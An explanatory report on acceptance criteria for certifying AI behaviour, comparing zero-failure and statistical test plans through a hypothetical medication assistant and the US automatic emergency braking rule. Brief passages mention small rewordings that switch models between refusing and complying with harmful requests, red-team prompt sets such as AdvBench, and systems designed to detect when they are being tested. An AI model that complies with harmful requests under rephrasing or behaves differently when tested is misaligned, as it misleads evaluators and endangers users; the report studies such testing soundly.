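# Zero-failure and statistical acceptance criteria for certifying AI behaviour

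## What an acceptance criterion is and how the two kinds differ

An acceptance criterion is a rule, set before testing begins, that turns test results into a decision to approve or refuse a system. Factories have long used such rules to accept or reject batches of goods. The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (quoted from Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*). The Act asks for an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues found in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that, in early 2026, no adopted standard, guideline or court decision explained what that level was. Somebody therefore has to choose the threshold, and Levy and Perl argue in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) that it should not be the developer. They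 also argue that how much failure is acceptable cannot be determined from the system's behaviour or its training data.

Most proposals follow one of two patterns. Under a zero-failure rule, the tester runs the system through a finite set of scenarios and refuses to approve it if it fails any of them. Under a statistical rule, the tester draws a random sample of cases, works out how high the failure rate could plausibly be given the results, and approves the system if that figure is below a stated limit.

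### An assistant that answers medication questions

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines, such as what dose to take, what to do after missing one, and which drugs not to take together. A regulator must decide whether pharmacies may offer it, and can test it on up to 300 scenarios. A trial is one run of the assistant, which the regulator's pharmacists score as a pass or a failure. A clean run is a series of trials with no failures.

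The regulator must first define a failure, which here is an answer that could harm a patient who followed it. Telling the patient to ask a pharmacist harms nobody and so passes, which means an assistant that gave only that reply would never fail but would be useless. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a comparison of three families of language models in which the versions tuned to follow instructions were right more often, but also dodged fewer questions and produced more plausible wrong answers. Human checkers missed some of those errors, particularly on hard questions. The result can therefore change considerably depending on whether a dodge counts as a failure and whether the checkers catch the bad answers.

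The failure rate is the probability that the assistant fails on a case drawn from a stated population of cases. The population must be stated because the same software can fail often for one group of users and hardly ever for another. The assistant would get far more questions about drug combinations on a hospital ward where most patients take ten drugs than in a high-street pharmacy. The operational profile lists the kinds of case the system will meet in use, with the probability of each. For the pharmacy, it might be 60% questions about doses, 30% about missed doses and 10% about combinations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on workflows built from several language models, describes two ways to get these probabilities. The team can estimate them from a log of past use or simply declare them.

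Even when testers score every result correctly, the measured accuracy can mislead them if the mix of test cases differs from the mix in actual use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure about 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the accuracy is 90.7%.

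The regulator cannot observe the assistant's failure rate, only the results of 300 trials, from which it can compute an upper confidence bound. At 95% confidence, this bound falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. If the regulator draws the 300 cases at random from the operational profile and the assistant passes all of them, the bound is about 0.99%. That figure comes from a table in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples in which the inspector found no defects. The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests, though people often misread it as the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 0.99% of the time.

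The ASTM standard also corrects for inspectors who miss defects. If the pharmacists overlook one harmful answer in five, the bound after the same zero-failure run rises to about 1.24%.

If the regulator sets the limit at 1%, it can make two kinds of error. It can approve an assistant whose failure rate exceeds the limit (a false approval) or refuse one whose rate is acceptably low (a false refusal). Course notes from the University of Rhode Island give the older names from factory inspection, which are consumer's risk for accepting a bad batch and producer's risk for rejecting a good one. In the example, a false approval harms patients. A false refusal mostly harms the company, but it also harms any patients who would have been better off with the assistant.

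### The source of the cases and the number of failures allowed

*What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines such a plan as a sampling scheme plus a set of rules for making decisions. The regulator can choose the source of the cases and the number of failures allowed separately, which gives four combinations. Arguments about AI testing tend to treat these as one choice. Zero-failure rules usually come with a fixed list of scenarios and statistical rules always come with a random sample, so the number of failures allowed can look like the only difference.

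| Source of the 300 cases | No failures allowed | Some failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The assistant passed these 300 scenarios on this occasion. No measured conclusion about other questions. | The assistant reached a pass mark on this list. No measured conclusion about other questions, and the regulator knows of scenarios it failed. |
| Random draw from expected use | The failure rate in expected use is below about 0.99%, at 95% confidence. | The same kind of conclusion with a higher bound: about 2.1% after two failures. |

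Testing for zero failures on a random sample is a statistical test. If the assistant failed on 1% or more of the questions patients ask, fewer than 5% of random samples of 300 questions would produce no failures, so a result of no failures lets the regulator draw a conclusion about questions nobody tested. With a limit of 1% and 300 trials, a statistical rule approves the assistant only if it passes every trial. A zero-failure rule requires the same score but supports a different conclusion.

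A clean run on a fixed list supports no such calculation, because the cases were not chosen at random. The assistant might fail on a fifth of real questions and still pass the list every time, if the list contains none of the questions it fails. An experienced pharmacist who wrote 300 hard scenarios and watched the assistant handle every one would have good reason to feel reassured, but could not put a number on that reassurance. The exception is a list that contains every case the system will ever meet, which is possible for a railway interlocking with a few hundred states but not for an assistant that lets patients type whatever they like.

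Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare language models, usually allow some failures and are not drawn at random from use, which puts them in the table's upper right cell. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things a benchmark score might measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, notes that generalized accuracy is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be included in the set. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither measures performance on the questions users ask. Researchers at Princeton University, who tested 14 frontier models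 in more than 500 benchmark runs, cite a growing number of field reports of a gap between benchmark results and results in deployment.

A random sample supports conclusions only about the population it came from. If the regulator draws 300 questions from a bank of 10,000 that a textbook publisher wrote, the bound applies to that bank, and extending it to patients requires a separate argument that their questions resemble those in the bank. ASTM's standard assumes a probability sample, meaning that a chance process picks the items and every possible sample has a known probability of selection. Questions that volunteers send in do not qualify. The simple calculation also requires independent trials, and Zhao warns that 2,000 responses that share users, documents or conversation history can hold much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

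Zhao also gives a worked example of a statistical rule, for a customer-support assistant that handles billing disputes. The buyer accepts a version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%, a threshold Zhao stresses is hypothetical. Applied to 300 random medication questions, the rule would accept an assistant with two failures, because the bound would be about 2.1%. Three failures would raise the bound to about 2.6%, so the rule would reject the assistant even though its observed failure rate is only 1%. The bound is higher than the observed rate because it allows for the uncertainty of testing only 300 cases.

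### Why people favour one rule or the other

A zero-failure rule is attractive partly because everyone can see what the system must do, and anyone with the list can repeat the test. Nobody has to agree on an operational profile first, which matters when the regulator and the company may end up in court. A list can also guarantee that the test includes a rare and dangerous case. If one question in 10,000 concerns an overdose in a small child, a random sample of 300 questions has about a 3% chance of including one.

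There is also a moral argument for the rule. During testing, the assistant might tell a patient on the blood thinner warfarin that ibuprofen is safe to add, when the combination can cause serious bleeding. A regulator who approves the assistant anyway has knowingly let that answer through, and a bound below the limit is a poor justification to give the family of a patient who acts on it. The case for the rule is stronger still in conventional software. A design fault in a fixed, deterministic program shows itself every time the same input meets the same internal state, so one failed test reveals a defect that is certain to recur under those conditions, and engineers can usually find and remove it.

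Wiesbrock thinks this reasoning fails for machine learning. Nobody can locate the line of code that made a neural network mistake a panda for a gibbon, and researchers can probably always find another picture that the network gets wrong. One failure therefore does not show that the system is defective, and a user might be content with one error in 10,000. If the medication assistant's true failure rate is one in 1,000, a tenth of the 1% limit, a regulator who requires zero failures in 300 random trials would still reject it about 26% of the time.

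Counting known faults can also lead developers to prioritise the wrong repairs. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A statistical rule rewards developers for finding the five-year fault, but they can satisfy a zero-failure rule with any repair that clears the list, even one that covers only the listed cases.

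The argument from averages has a weakness, though, because a failure rate counts a fatal answer and a mildly harmful one alike unless it separates them by severity. Zhao's billing rule does this by counting only failures above a set severity. For medicines, a regulator would probably want several failure-rate limits, with a much lower one for answers that could kill.

European law already applies the statistical approach to systems that warn drowsy drivers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) explains that a set of defined tests cannot fully examine such a system, because no programmable machine reproduces a tired human. Manufacturers instead test the system on at least ten people. It passes if its average sensitivity, the share of drowsy episodes in which it gives a warning, exceeds 40%, or if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval exceeds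 20%. The thresholds are slightly lower for open-road tests. A system that misses half of all drowsy episodes can therefore pass, and the Commission acknowledges that it chose a level that immature technology could attain. The Commission prefers the confidence-interval criterion, which is the only one of the two that allows for variation between drivers. Participants must match the vehicle's intended drivers but need not be chosen at random, so this test is looser than the statistical rule for the medication assistant. In March 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on this test, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

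### Why AI systems make the choice harder

The output of many AI systems varies from run to run. *Statement 26* of the Australian government's AI testing standard warns agencies that a single run of a test case may not be enough to determine success or failure, and cites the drowsiness rule as a model. NIST researchers measured this variation in a group of language models. The models scored about 83% on each of two sets of puzzles, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, but they answered individual fallacy questions less consistently than individual table questions. One passed trial therefore does not show that such a system will reliably pass even the listed scenario.

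Repeating each scenario helps with this but also makes a zero-failure rule much harder to pass. Suppose the assistant fails any given scenario one time in 1,000, at random. If the regulator runs all 300 scenarios ten times each and demands no failures, the assistant has about a 5% chance of approval.

Patients can also phrase one question in countless ways, and the phrasing can change the answer. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is an old model and an extreme result. Levy and Perl cite more recent work in which small changes of syntax switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A fixed list with one wording per question misses this variation. A random sample includes it only if the regulator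 draws wordings as well as topics from the way patients write.

A mathematical proof that the assistant never gives a harmful answer would make both rules unnecessary. Researchers have proved safety properties for small networks, including networks of about 300 neurons in an aircraft collision-avoidance system. According to Levy and Perl, these exact methods become unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons, and they require full access to the model's internals, which commercial developers rarely give. A proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of a harmful answer about medicines, and the regulator in the example has only its pharmacists' judgement.

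## How many trials a pass requires and what allowing some failures changes

The bound of 0.99% after 300 passed trials comes from a short calculation. Suppose the medication assistant fails on a share p of patients' questions, and the regulator draws questions at random. The assistant passes any one trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator wants this probability to be small for an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit, because it is the chance of approving an assistant that should not pass. If α is the largest such chance the regulator will accept, the test needs enough trials that

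(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the clean-run formula:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, p is 0.01 and α is 0.05. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without a failure and a 13% chance of answering 200. The chance is just above 5% for 298 questions and 4.95% for 299, so the regulator needs 299 trials. An assistant that fails more often has a smaller chance of passing, so 299 trials are also enough for every failure rate above the limit. Kaur (2026) reaches the same number in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and seven of the eight public test suites in Kaur's audit exceed it.

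The same calculation can also give an upper confidence bound on the failure rate from the number of trials passed. After n passes and no failures, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), the failure rate at which n straight passes would have probability α. For a 95% bound, α is 0.05. Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If a model gives no harmful output on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.58% and the exact formula gives 0.57%.

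The number of trials required is therefore inversely proportional to the failure-rate limit. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) tabulate the requirement for industrial safety software in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. At 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 failure-free demands, and a rate below one in 10,000 requires 30,000. Raising the confidence to 99% increases these numbers to about 4,600 and 46,000, which is a much smaller increase than the tenfold one needed for a limit ten times stricter.

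Ladkin and Littlewood also describe 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its target, which is the common misreading. That chance depends on how good one thought the software was beforehand, which a Bayesian calculation includes explicitly. Kaur calculates that, for someone undecided between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 trials without a failure should double the odds in favour of 0.5%, and 458 should multiply them by ten. By the same arithmetic, 299 clean trials multiply the odds by about 4.5, so a sceptic who initially thought 1% nine times as likely as 0.5% would still think 1% more likely.

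### The bound when some trials fail

If the assistant fails k of its n trials, the regulator can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It extends the reasoning behind the clean run. Start from the observed failure rate and imagine the true rate rising little by little. As it rises, a result with only k failures, or fewer, becomes harder to get by luck. The bound is the rate at which the probability of such a result has fallen to 5%. In symbols, it is the value of p that solves

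Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways of choosing which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation turns back into the clean-run formula.

In 300 trials, a single failure raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%. To keep the bound under 1%, the regulator needs 473 trials in total if the plan allows one failure, 628 if it allows two and 1,049 if it allows five. The regulator must choose among these plans before testing starts.

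The plan that allows five failures is no more lenient at the 1% limit than the plan that allows none, because an assistant with a 1% failure rate has the same 5% chance of approval under all four plans. Allowing failures weakens the protection only if the regulator doesn't increase the number of trials. With 300 trials and two failures allowed, an assistant that fails 1% of the time would pass 42% of the time.

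### Operating characteristic curves

The plans differ in how likely they are to approve a good assistant. An operating characteristic curve plots the probability that a test plan approves a system against the system's true failure rate. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* defines a plan of this type by its sample size and its acceptance number, the largest number of failures that still earns a pass. The table gives points on the curves of the four plans, calculated from the binomial formula above.

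| Plan | True rate 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures allowed | 74% | 55% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 473 trials, one allowed | 92% | 76% | 32% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 628 trials, two allowed | 97% | 87% | 39% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,049 trials, five allowed | 99.9% | 98% | 57% | 5% | under 0.1% |

An assistant that fails once in 500 questions has a failure rate one-fifth of the limit. The clean-run plan still rejects it 45% of the time, while the plan with five allowed failures rejects it 2% of the time. The extra 750 trials protect the company, and the patients who would benefit from the assistant, from a wrongful rejection. They add almost no protection for patients whom a bad assistant would harm, since every plan already rejects nearly all assistants with a failure rate of 2%.

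The choice of plan determines how low a company must get its assistant's failure rate. To have a 95% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, the assistant needs a failure rate of about one in 5,800, which is 58 times lower than the limit. Under the plan that allows five failures, one in 400 is enough. A regulator who wants one in 5,800 could set a lower limit instead of relying on the zero-failure plan, which an assistant with a failure rate of one in 500 still passes more than half the time.

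*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) describes the same problem in US military testing. Planners have traditionally set one requirement, such as success in 90% of attempts, and asked for statistical evidence that the system exceeds it. With 50 trials and one failure allowed, a system that succeeds 95% of the time, and so fails half as often as the requirement permits, has only a 28% chance of acceptance. Allowing a second failure raises that to 54%. Truett advises stating two success rates, one that should pass the test and one that should fail, and agreeing on a tolerable risk of error at each. These four values determine the number of trials and the number of failures allowed.

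For the medication assistant, the regulator might decide that a product with a failure rate of 0.2% should pass at least 95% of the time and one with a rate of 1% at most 5% of the time. The smallest of these plans that meets both requirements allows four failures in 913 trials. If a pharmacist takes ten minutes to score an answer, scoring takes about 152 hours, compared with about 50 for the 299 trials of the zero-failure plan. Spending the extra hundred hours seems worthwhile to avoid rejecting a good product, but it could easily not be worthwhile to run the extra trials if each one needed a road test or a panel of specialists.

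### Looking at the results before the test is over

The plans above fix the number of trials in advance, but in practice someone watches the results as they come in. One harmless shortcut is for the regulator to stop and refuse the assistant once it has failed more often than the plan allows. Under the clean-run plan, an assistant that fails 5% of the time would last about 20 trials on average.

Extending a test after a disappointing result makes a wrongful approval more likely. Suppose the assistant fails once in 299 trials, and the regulator runs another 174 because the 473-trial plan allows one failure. Either plan alone has a 5% chance of approving an assistant with a 1% failure rate. Trying the first and then the second raises that chance to 7.6%, because the assistant has two opportunities to pass by luck. If the regulator continues to 628 and then 1,049 trials if necessary, and approves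 the assistant as soon as it meets any plan's condition, the chance is nearly 12%. These figures assume that the assistant doesn't change during testing. Testing again after a repair raises further problems.

Medical researchers met the problem decades ago. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe how McPherson, a statistician, explained it to doctors. If researchers test a clinical trial's accumulating data ten times, each with a nominal 5% chance of a false positive, the overall chance is nearly 20%. His remedy was to plan the ten tests in advance and use a threshold of 1.07% for each.

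If the regulator recomputed the ordinary bound after every trial, with no limit on the number of trials, an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1% would be certain to pass eventually. The statistician Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a later anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) points out that the usual fixed-sample intervals for AI evaluation have the same weakness. Their guarantee holds when the number of questions is chosen beforehand, but may fail when the results determine when to stop.

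An anytime-valid bound fixes this because it holds at every sample size simultaneously. At 95% confidence, the chance that the bound ever falls below the true failure rate during the test is at most 5%. The regulator can therefore check the results after each trial and stop for any reason.

Ramdas and colleagues explain such bounds through betting, and a simple version of the game can be played with the medication assistant. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the assistant fails at least 1% of the time. The gambler suspects that the true rate is 0.2%, so each pass multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, leaving a fifth. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the game is fair, because the many small gains balance the occasional large loss on average. If the rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. By Ville's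 inequality, the chance of turning £1 into £20 in such a game is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The regulator can therefore approve the assistant whenever the gambler's money reaches £20, and the chance of a false approval is at most 5%.

The assistant passes the betting test after 373 trials with no failures, 574 with one, 775 with two and 1,378 with five, so each failure adds about 200 trials. The fixed plans needed 299, 473, 628 and 1,049 trials for the same numbers of failures. The betting test therefore needs between a fifth and a third more trials, but it can be stopped at any moment and the regulator does not have to guess in advance how many failures to allow.

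With the bet on 0.2%, an assistant may never win approval even though it is within the limit. If its true failure rate is between about 0.5% and 1%, the gambler's money dwindles in a typical long test, because the occasional loss of four-fifths outweighs the small gains between failures. The average winnings are still positive, but only because of a few very lucky runs. The usual remedy is to split the £1 among many bets, each on a different failure rate. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives a bound for pass-or-fail data in this way, by averaging over a range of rates.

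Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds a second stopping point, at which the tester refuses the system. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses it to return one of three verdicts after every trial: pass, fail or continue. In its worked example, an agent should succeed 90% of the time and the test must catch one that succeeds only 80% of the time. A fixed-sample test needs about 109 trials, and Wald's approximations suggest that the sequential version would need about half as many on average. In the medication example, the regulator would refuse the assistant once the gambler's £1 had shrunk to 5p, which happens if two failures occur in the first 29 trials. By similar approximations, an assistant with a 0.2% failure rate would need about 600 trials on average, and one with a 1% rate about 400, compared with 913 for the fixed plan with the same two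 limits on error. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two failure rates being compared.

Anyone using a ready-made anytime-valid bound should check which kind it is, because some require impractically many trials when failures are rare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, describes one of the simplest. It divides the 5% error allowance among all possible looks, giving the nth look a share of 6/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to one, and applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, at each look. This is valid, but the medication assistant would need about 139,000 clean trials to pass. The main reason is that Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a failure rate of one half would produce. Even with a single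 look, it would require about 15,000 clean trials, compared with 299 under the clean-run formula.

### When trials are not independent

The clean-run formula multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which is correct only if the outcome of one trial carries no information about the next. For ordinary software, Ladkin and Littlewood say this requires that the program begin each trial in the same state, that its probability of failure stay constant during the test, and that the testers notice every failure. For the medication assistant, this means starting each question in a fresh conversation, clearing any stored memory of earlier conversations, and keeping the company from updating the model during the test.

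Engineers still disagree about how often software meets these conditions. Daniels and Tudor argued that treating software runs like independent coin tosses is flawed. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replied that their examples did not meet the conditions for using the method. That reply defends the mathematics, but a regulator still has to check whether a particular test meets those conditions.

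Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how much can go wrong if it did not. They use a model with two parameters: x, the overall failure rate, and λ, the probability that a failure on one trial is followed by a failure on the next. The probability of a clean run is then

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

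When λ equals x, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. A higher λ clusters the failures, leaving longer clean stretches between them. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 299 independent trials without a failure. That chance rises to 22% if half of all failures are immediately followed by another, and to 73% if nine in ten are. If λ is 1, the first trial determines all the others, and the assistant has a 99% chance of passing a test of any length.

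Salako and Zhao conclude from this that an assessor who thinks the trials might be positively correlated, and who always assumes the worst that the evidence permits, should become more confident early in a clean run and then steadily less so. Eventually the run starts to look like a sign that the test is too easy or that the scorers are missing failures. This is a worst case, and their preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor assigns some probability to the software having no faults at all. Still, a regulator who sees 10,000 passes and no failures would do well to check the scoring before accepting the result.

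#### Families of similar prompts

Correlation in AI tests often comes from how developers write them. A test author may write 30 question templates and fill each with ten drug names, producing 300 questions. If the assistant mishandles one question from a template about missed doses, it will probably mishandle some of the other nine. The correlation arises because the author chooses a group of similar questions and then takes several from it. If the regulator instead draws every question separately and at random from patients' questions, the trials are independent even though many of the questions are similar.

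Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of questions per family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In Kaur's two examples, families of ten with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 1.9, so 300 questions are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and families of 25 with the same correlation have a design effect of 3.4.

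Kaur warns against treating the 158 as a count of trials in the Clopper–Pearson formula. The design effect describes how much an average varies from sample to sample, which is not quite what determines the chance of a run with no failures. A better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate and those rates vary around the overall one. With families of ten, a correlation of 0.1 and an overall failure rate of 1%, an assistant has a 12% chance of passing all 300 questions under this model. Using 158 as the number of trials gives 20%, and treating all 300 questions as independent gives 5%. To bring the chance below 5% under the beta-binomial model, the regulator would need 43 families, or 430 questions.

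The regulator also has to estimate ρ from earlier versions of the assistant or assume a cautious value, because a run with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. Plans that allow failures have a small advantage here, because the regulator can see whether any failures that occur came from the same family.

#### Prompts, outputs and the unit of a trial

Repeating a prompt is the extreme case of testing with similar prompts. Suppose the regulator asks 60 questions five times each and the assistant passes all 300 runs. If each answer's correctness depends entirely on the question, the runs count as only 60 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9% instead of 0.99%. If the assistant is equally likely to fail on every question and its failures are purely random, all 300 runs count. Most cases fall between these two. For estimating the failure rate across patients' questions,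 asking 300 different questions once each is never worse than asking 60 five times, and is usually better.

Repeating a prompt measures the failure rate for that prompt only. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples many outputs for a single prompt and stops when an anytime-valid bound shows that the failure rate is above or below a limit. The regulator could use this to check whether the assistant reliably handles the question about warfarin and ibuprofen, but the result wouldn't cover the other questions patients ask.

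A trial can also be larger than a single prompt. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to count each hour as a trial. Hours within one session share the same internal state, so the plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shut-down, and the log contains far fewer of those. Kaur applies similar reasoning to experts who attack a model by hand. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has completed one trial. Another trial requires starting again with a different expert or a new random seed, carrying nothing over from the first attempt.

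The unit also changes what a limit means. If each of the assistant's answers independently has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, a set of five answers to a question has about a 1% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A 1% limit per answer is therefore about five times looser than a 1% limit per set of five.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, an early version of its language model, shows how easily this is overlooked. It reported on a test with 328 prompts withheld for evaluation. In four cases, a scoring system judged the model's response more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating this as four failures in 328 trials gives a failure rate of 1.2%, for which Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts, not individual responses.

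Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment, but the card does not give enough information to calculate it. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been from four to 20 bad responses, which would put the observed rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. According to the card, one of the flagged prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled responses, which suggests that failures clustered by prompt. Kaur also reviewed nine disclosures by leading AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how strongly outcomes within a group of related trials were correlated.

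## A zero-failure rule in law: automatic emergency braking

The United States has a zero-failure rule for automatic emergency braking, a system that must perceive its surroundings and decide what to do. The system uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not braked or is braking too gently. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards, required it on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA estimates in the published rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), that the requirement will save at least 362 lives a year.

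Under this standard, FMVSS No. 127, testers drive a car towards a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin on a track. Speeds go up to 80 km/h when nobody presses the brake pedal, and up to 100 km/h when a robot presses it as a driver might. The car fails if it touches the target in any run, however many other runs it completes.

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own models meet every standard, and they don't need regulators' approval before sale. NHTSA later buys some of the cars and tests them, and a failed test can lead to a recall. The rule therefore matters most at the design stage, when the manufacturer decides how much margin to allow for a test that NHTSA might run later.

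### Ranges of speed and distance

For many test settings, NHTSA's standard gives a range, and the testers may choose any value within it. In one test, two cars travel in line at 80 km/h, with a gap of anywhere from 12 to 40 metres, and the one in front brakes. A manufacturer therefore can't tune its system to a few known cases. But the testers don't draw their cases at random from real traffic, so passing every test doesn't measure the failure rate on the road.

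Since one contact is enough to fail, a car must cope with the hardest combination the ranges allow. In one test, a mannequin steps into the road from behind an obstructing vehicle. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, found that the permitted tolerances could make this test harder than the agency had intended. It calculated that a car 1.57 metres wide would normally have about 0.35 seconds to detect the mannequin and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds if the testers positioned both vehicles at the edge of the tolerances. The Alliance considered this impossible for any system.

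In its reply to the carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) confirmed that the tolerances could shrink an intended gap of one metre to 75 centimetres, and rewrote them. This oversight would hardly affect a car's average over many random runs, but under a zero-failure rule it could have made an otherwise good car fail.

The agency also wrote the pre-test conditions to stop manufacturers from designing systems that detect an upcoming test. Testers may drive the car in any direction for any length of time beforehand, with the tank or battery anywhere from 5% to 100% full. If every test followed the same short drive on a full tank, a manufacturer could program the system to recognise this and brake more cautiously.

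### The request for repeated runs

In 2024 the Alliance and several carmakers petitioned NHTSA to let a car fail some of its runs. They suggested three possible rules. A car could pass by succeeding in five of seven runs, in three of five, or, if it failed its first run, in all of the next three.

They supported the request with the agency's own test results. According to NHTSA's summary of their case, at least one car made contact in at least one run of every test with a vehicle ahead. From 64 km/h upwards, fewer than half of the cars avoided contact in every run, and at 72 km/h only two models avoided contact. With a pedestrian mannequin, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 16 km/h, the lowest speed tested. At 65 km/h in the dark, no car succeeded every time. The best all-round performer in the 2023 tests avoided contact in every condition except the hardest, where it succeeded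 in two of five runs.

How lenient the three rules are depends on how often a car succeeds. Assuming independent runs, the table gives the chance of passing in one test condition under each rule and, for comparison, under a requirement of seven clean runs.

| Success rate per run | Five in seven | Three in five | Three more after a first failure | Seven in seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |
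| 95% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 70% |
| 80% | 85% | 94% | 90% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 50% | 56% | 0.8% |

A car that collides with the target in one run out of five would usually pass under any of the carmakers' rules. The five-in-seven rule is the best at rejecting bad cars. The rule that allows three more runs after a failure is the worst, because a car that avoids the target half the time has a 50% chance of passing on its first run.

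The rules become stricter when a car must pass in many conditions. Suppose NHTSA tests a car in 20 conditions and its success rate is the same in each. Under the five-in-seven rule, a car with an 80% success rate would pass in all 20 only 4% of the time, while a car with a 95% rate would do so 93% of the time. With only one run per condition, the second car's chance of passing in all of them would be 36%. Repeated runs would therefore mostly have helped fairly good cars.

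None of these rules is fully statistical, because none limits the failure rate. If a car succeeds in exactly five of seven runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that condition is 66%. Even after seven runs without a failure, the bound is 35%. The carmakers were asking the agency to tolerate failures but did not propose enough trials to show that failures were rare.

### Why the regulator refused

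NHTSA rejected the request in November 2024. The carmakers had pointed to FMVSS No. 135, an older standard for ordinary brakes, which allows several attempts at some tests. NHTSA replied that the older standard allows them because a human presses the pedal, and test drivers normally need three or four stops to achieve a car's best braking performance. In the new tests, the system brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal, so no human driver adds variation.

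This explains why the older standard allows retries, but not why the best car in 2023 hit the target in three runs out of five. The Alliance blamed variation in sensing and perception as well as in the brakes. It cited agency research on three vehicles whose automatic braking varied in timing by at least 0.15 seconds. Those tests were run at 40 km/h or less, but at 80 km/h a car travels 3.3 metres in 0.15 seconds.

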